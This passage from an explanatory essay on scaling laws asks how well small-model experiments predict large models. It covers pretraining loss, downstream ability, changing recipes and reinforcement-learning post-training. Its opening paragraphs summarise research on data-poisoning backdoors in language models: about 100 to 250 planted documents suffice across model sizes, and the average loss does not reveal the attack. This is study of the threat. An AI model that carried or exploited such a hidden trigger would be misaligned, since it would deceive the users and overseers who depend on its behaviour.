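Model size could have two opposing effects. A larger model sees more clean text, which might dilute the attack, but it also needs fewer examples to learn. The tests with different amounts of clean text suggest that there was little dilution to begin with. One possible reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict what the model has learned about the trigger.

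Souly and colleagues also found that the attack needed more planted documents when many of them were packed into the same batch. They suggest that, for the attack to work, a model has to go through a certain number of separate updates that include planted text. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack, at a rate that depended on how the planted documents had been distributed.

The threshold is known only roughly, to between 100 and 250 documents at each model size. A threshold that grew as the 0.3 power of model size could rise 2.5-fold over this range of model sizes and still fit between those values. The similar timing of the attacks makes such growth less likely, but the experiment cannot rule out a slow change with size, and larger models or more complicated behaviours might follow a different rule.

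A matching loss curve would not reveal this kind of attack. Even if the loss on every planted token were 10 nats too high, the average loss would rise by only 0.00035 nats in the smallest model and 0.000016 in the largest. Quantities that predict the average loss all have this limit. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to describe coarse statistics and average cases, and do not want it to describe everything. But safety researchers often need to know about rare cases, which may depend on different quantities.

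### Does loss determine ability?

Matched models end with different losses, so one would expect their abilities to differ too. The open question is whether the difference in loss fully explains the difference in abilities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that it does for models trained on the same data, even if their settings or tokenizers differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on this result.

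If this is right, the best match for a small, fully trained model is a large model stopped at the same loss. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' law, the 10-billion-parameter model in the example reaches the small model's final loss of 3.44 after about 400 million tokens, or 0.2% of its run. The law is hardly reliable so early in training, but it is clear that models of such different sizes can't be matched by both loss and stage of training.

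Other work casts doubt on how well loss predicts performance on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that as the loss falls, scores on some tasks improve predictably, while others get worse, change direction, vary erratically or show no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a count in which as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Changing the training data, validation data, task or experimental setup can alter the relation between loss and score, and even the kind of formula that fits it.

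Sudden jumps are less of an objection than they seem, because a scoring rule can create them. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right independently. The score then rises much more abruptly than the underlying skill:

| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

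A score that gives credit for each token would show steady progress. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that carefully chosen scores reduce the irregularity but do not remove it. Defenders of the link between loss and ability also reply that the relation can be irregular and still be the same for every model size. For example, a score might jump at a loss of 2.5 whether a small model reaches that loss late in training or a large one reaches it early.

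If this reply is right, loss is useful for comparing models but not for extrapolating from small models to larger ones. If a task score jumps at a loss that no small model reaches, experiments on small models will not predict the jump. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that factors other than compute and loss also affect task scores, so it trains a network to predict the scores from richer information. It still describes reliable prediction as a challenge.

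Evidence also suggests that loss doesn't perfectly predict performance, even when the data stay the same. Han and colleagues found that the weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss often did not give the best performance after fine-tuning. Equal loss may therefore be a good guide to what a model can do right after pretraining, but a weaker guide to what it can learn next.

### When the recipe changes

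All these comparisons assume that the small and large models share a recipe, meaning the same kind of data, architecture and training methods, but recipes change quickly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They judged the models by test scores, because losses are hard to compare when the training data differ. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

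Tokens per parameter has no term for the quality of the text or the design of the network, so researchers have to measure the coefficients of the loss law again after a change of recipe. The Reynolds number, by contrast, includes the density and viscosity of the fluid, so an engineer can use water to test a duct that will carry slow-moving air.

The trend in loss can change abruptly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these data for the evaluation organization METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

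The figures do not separate the effects of better recipes from those of larger training runs. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the results of two years of ordinary research arrived at once, after a period in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining, and that several larger runs followed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions concerns that a change of tokenizer or the small amount of test data distorted the curve, but doubts that the acceleration is an artifact. If the progress was real, whatever its cause, someone extrapolating from the models of 2022 to 2025 would have expected much higher losses in late 2026.

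The link between loss and ability can also change. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses although almost three years separate them. Most of the progress between them came from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. A major one is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

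Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured this effect across 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. At equal loss, models scored 6.9 points higher for each year later they were released. That is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open models improved.

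Loss is still informative in this analysis, since loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Pachocki argues that the later methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining produces. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, takes a middle position in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

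The METR trend itself shows a gap between loss and ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that two indices of ability did not improve faster when the loss did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

Post-training also adds quantities that the pretraining numbers don't include, such as the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of the model's reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months, around the time that most of its measures of ability accelerated. One index, from a test that allows only five attempts and no external tools, did not accelerate, so conclusions about ability also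 depend on the conditions of the test.

Researchers have not settled on a dimensionless group for post-training comparable to tokens per parameter, and settings copied from a small model may not work for a large one. Suppose a model gets eight attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning and learns only from problems it solves at least once. A small model that succeeds on 1% of attempts learns from about 8% of the problems, while a large model that succeeds on 50% learns from nearly all of them. It would be more natural to match the number of attempts times the success rate than the number of attempts alone. But as with learning rate times curvature, an experimenter could set this product at the start but could not keep it fixed, because the success rate rises as the model learns.
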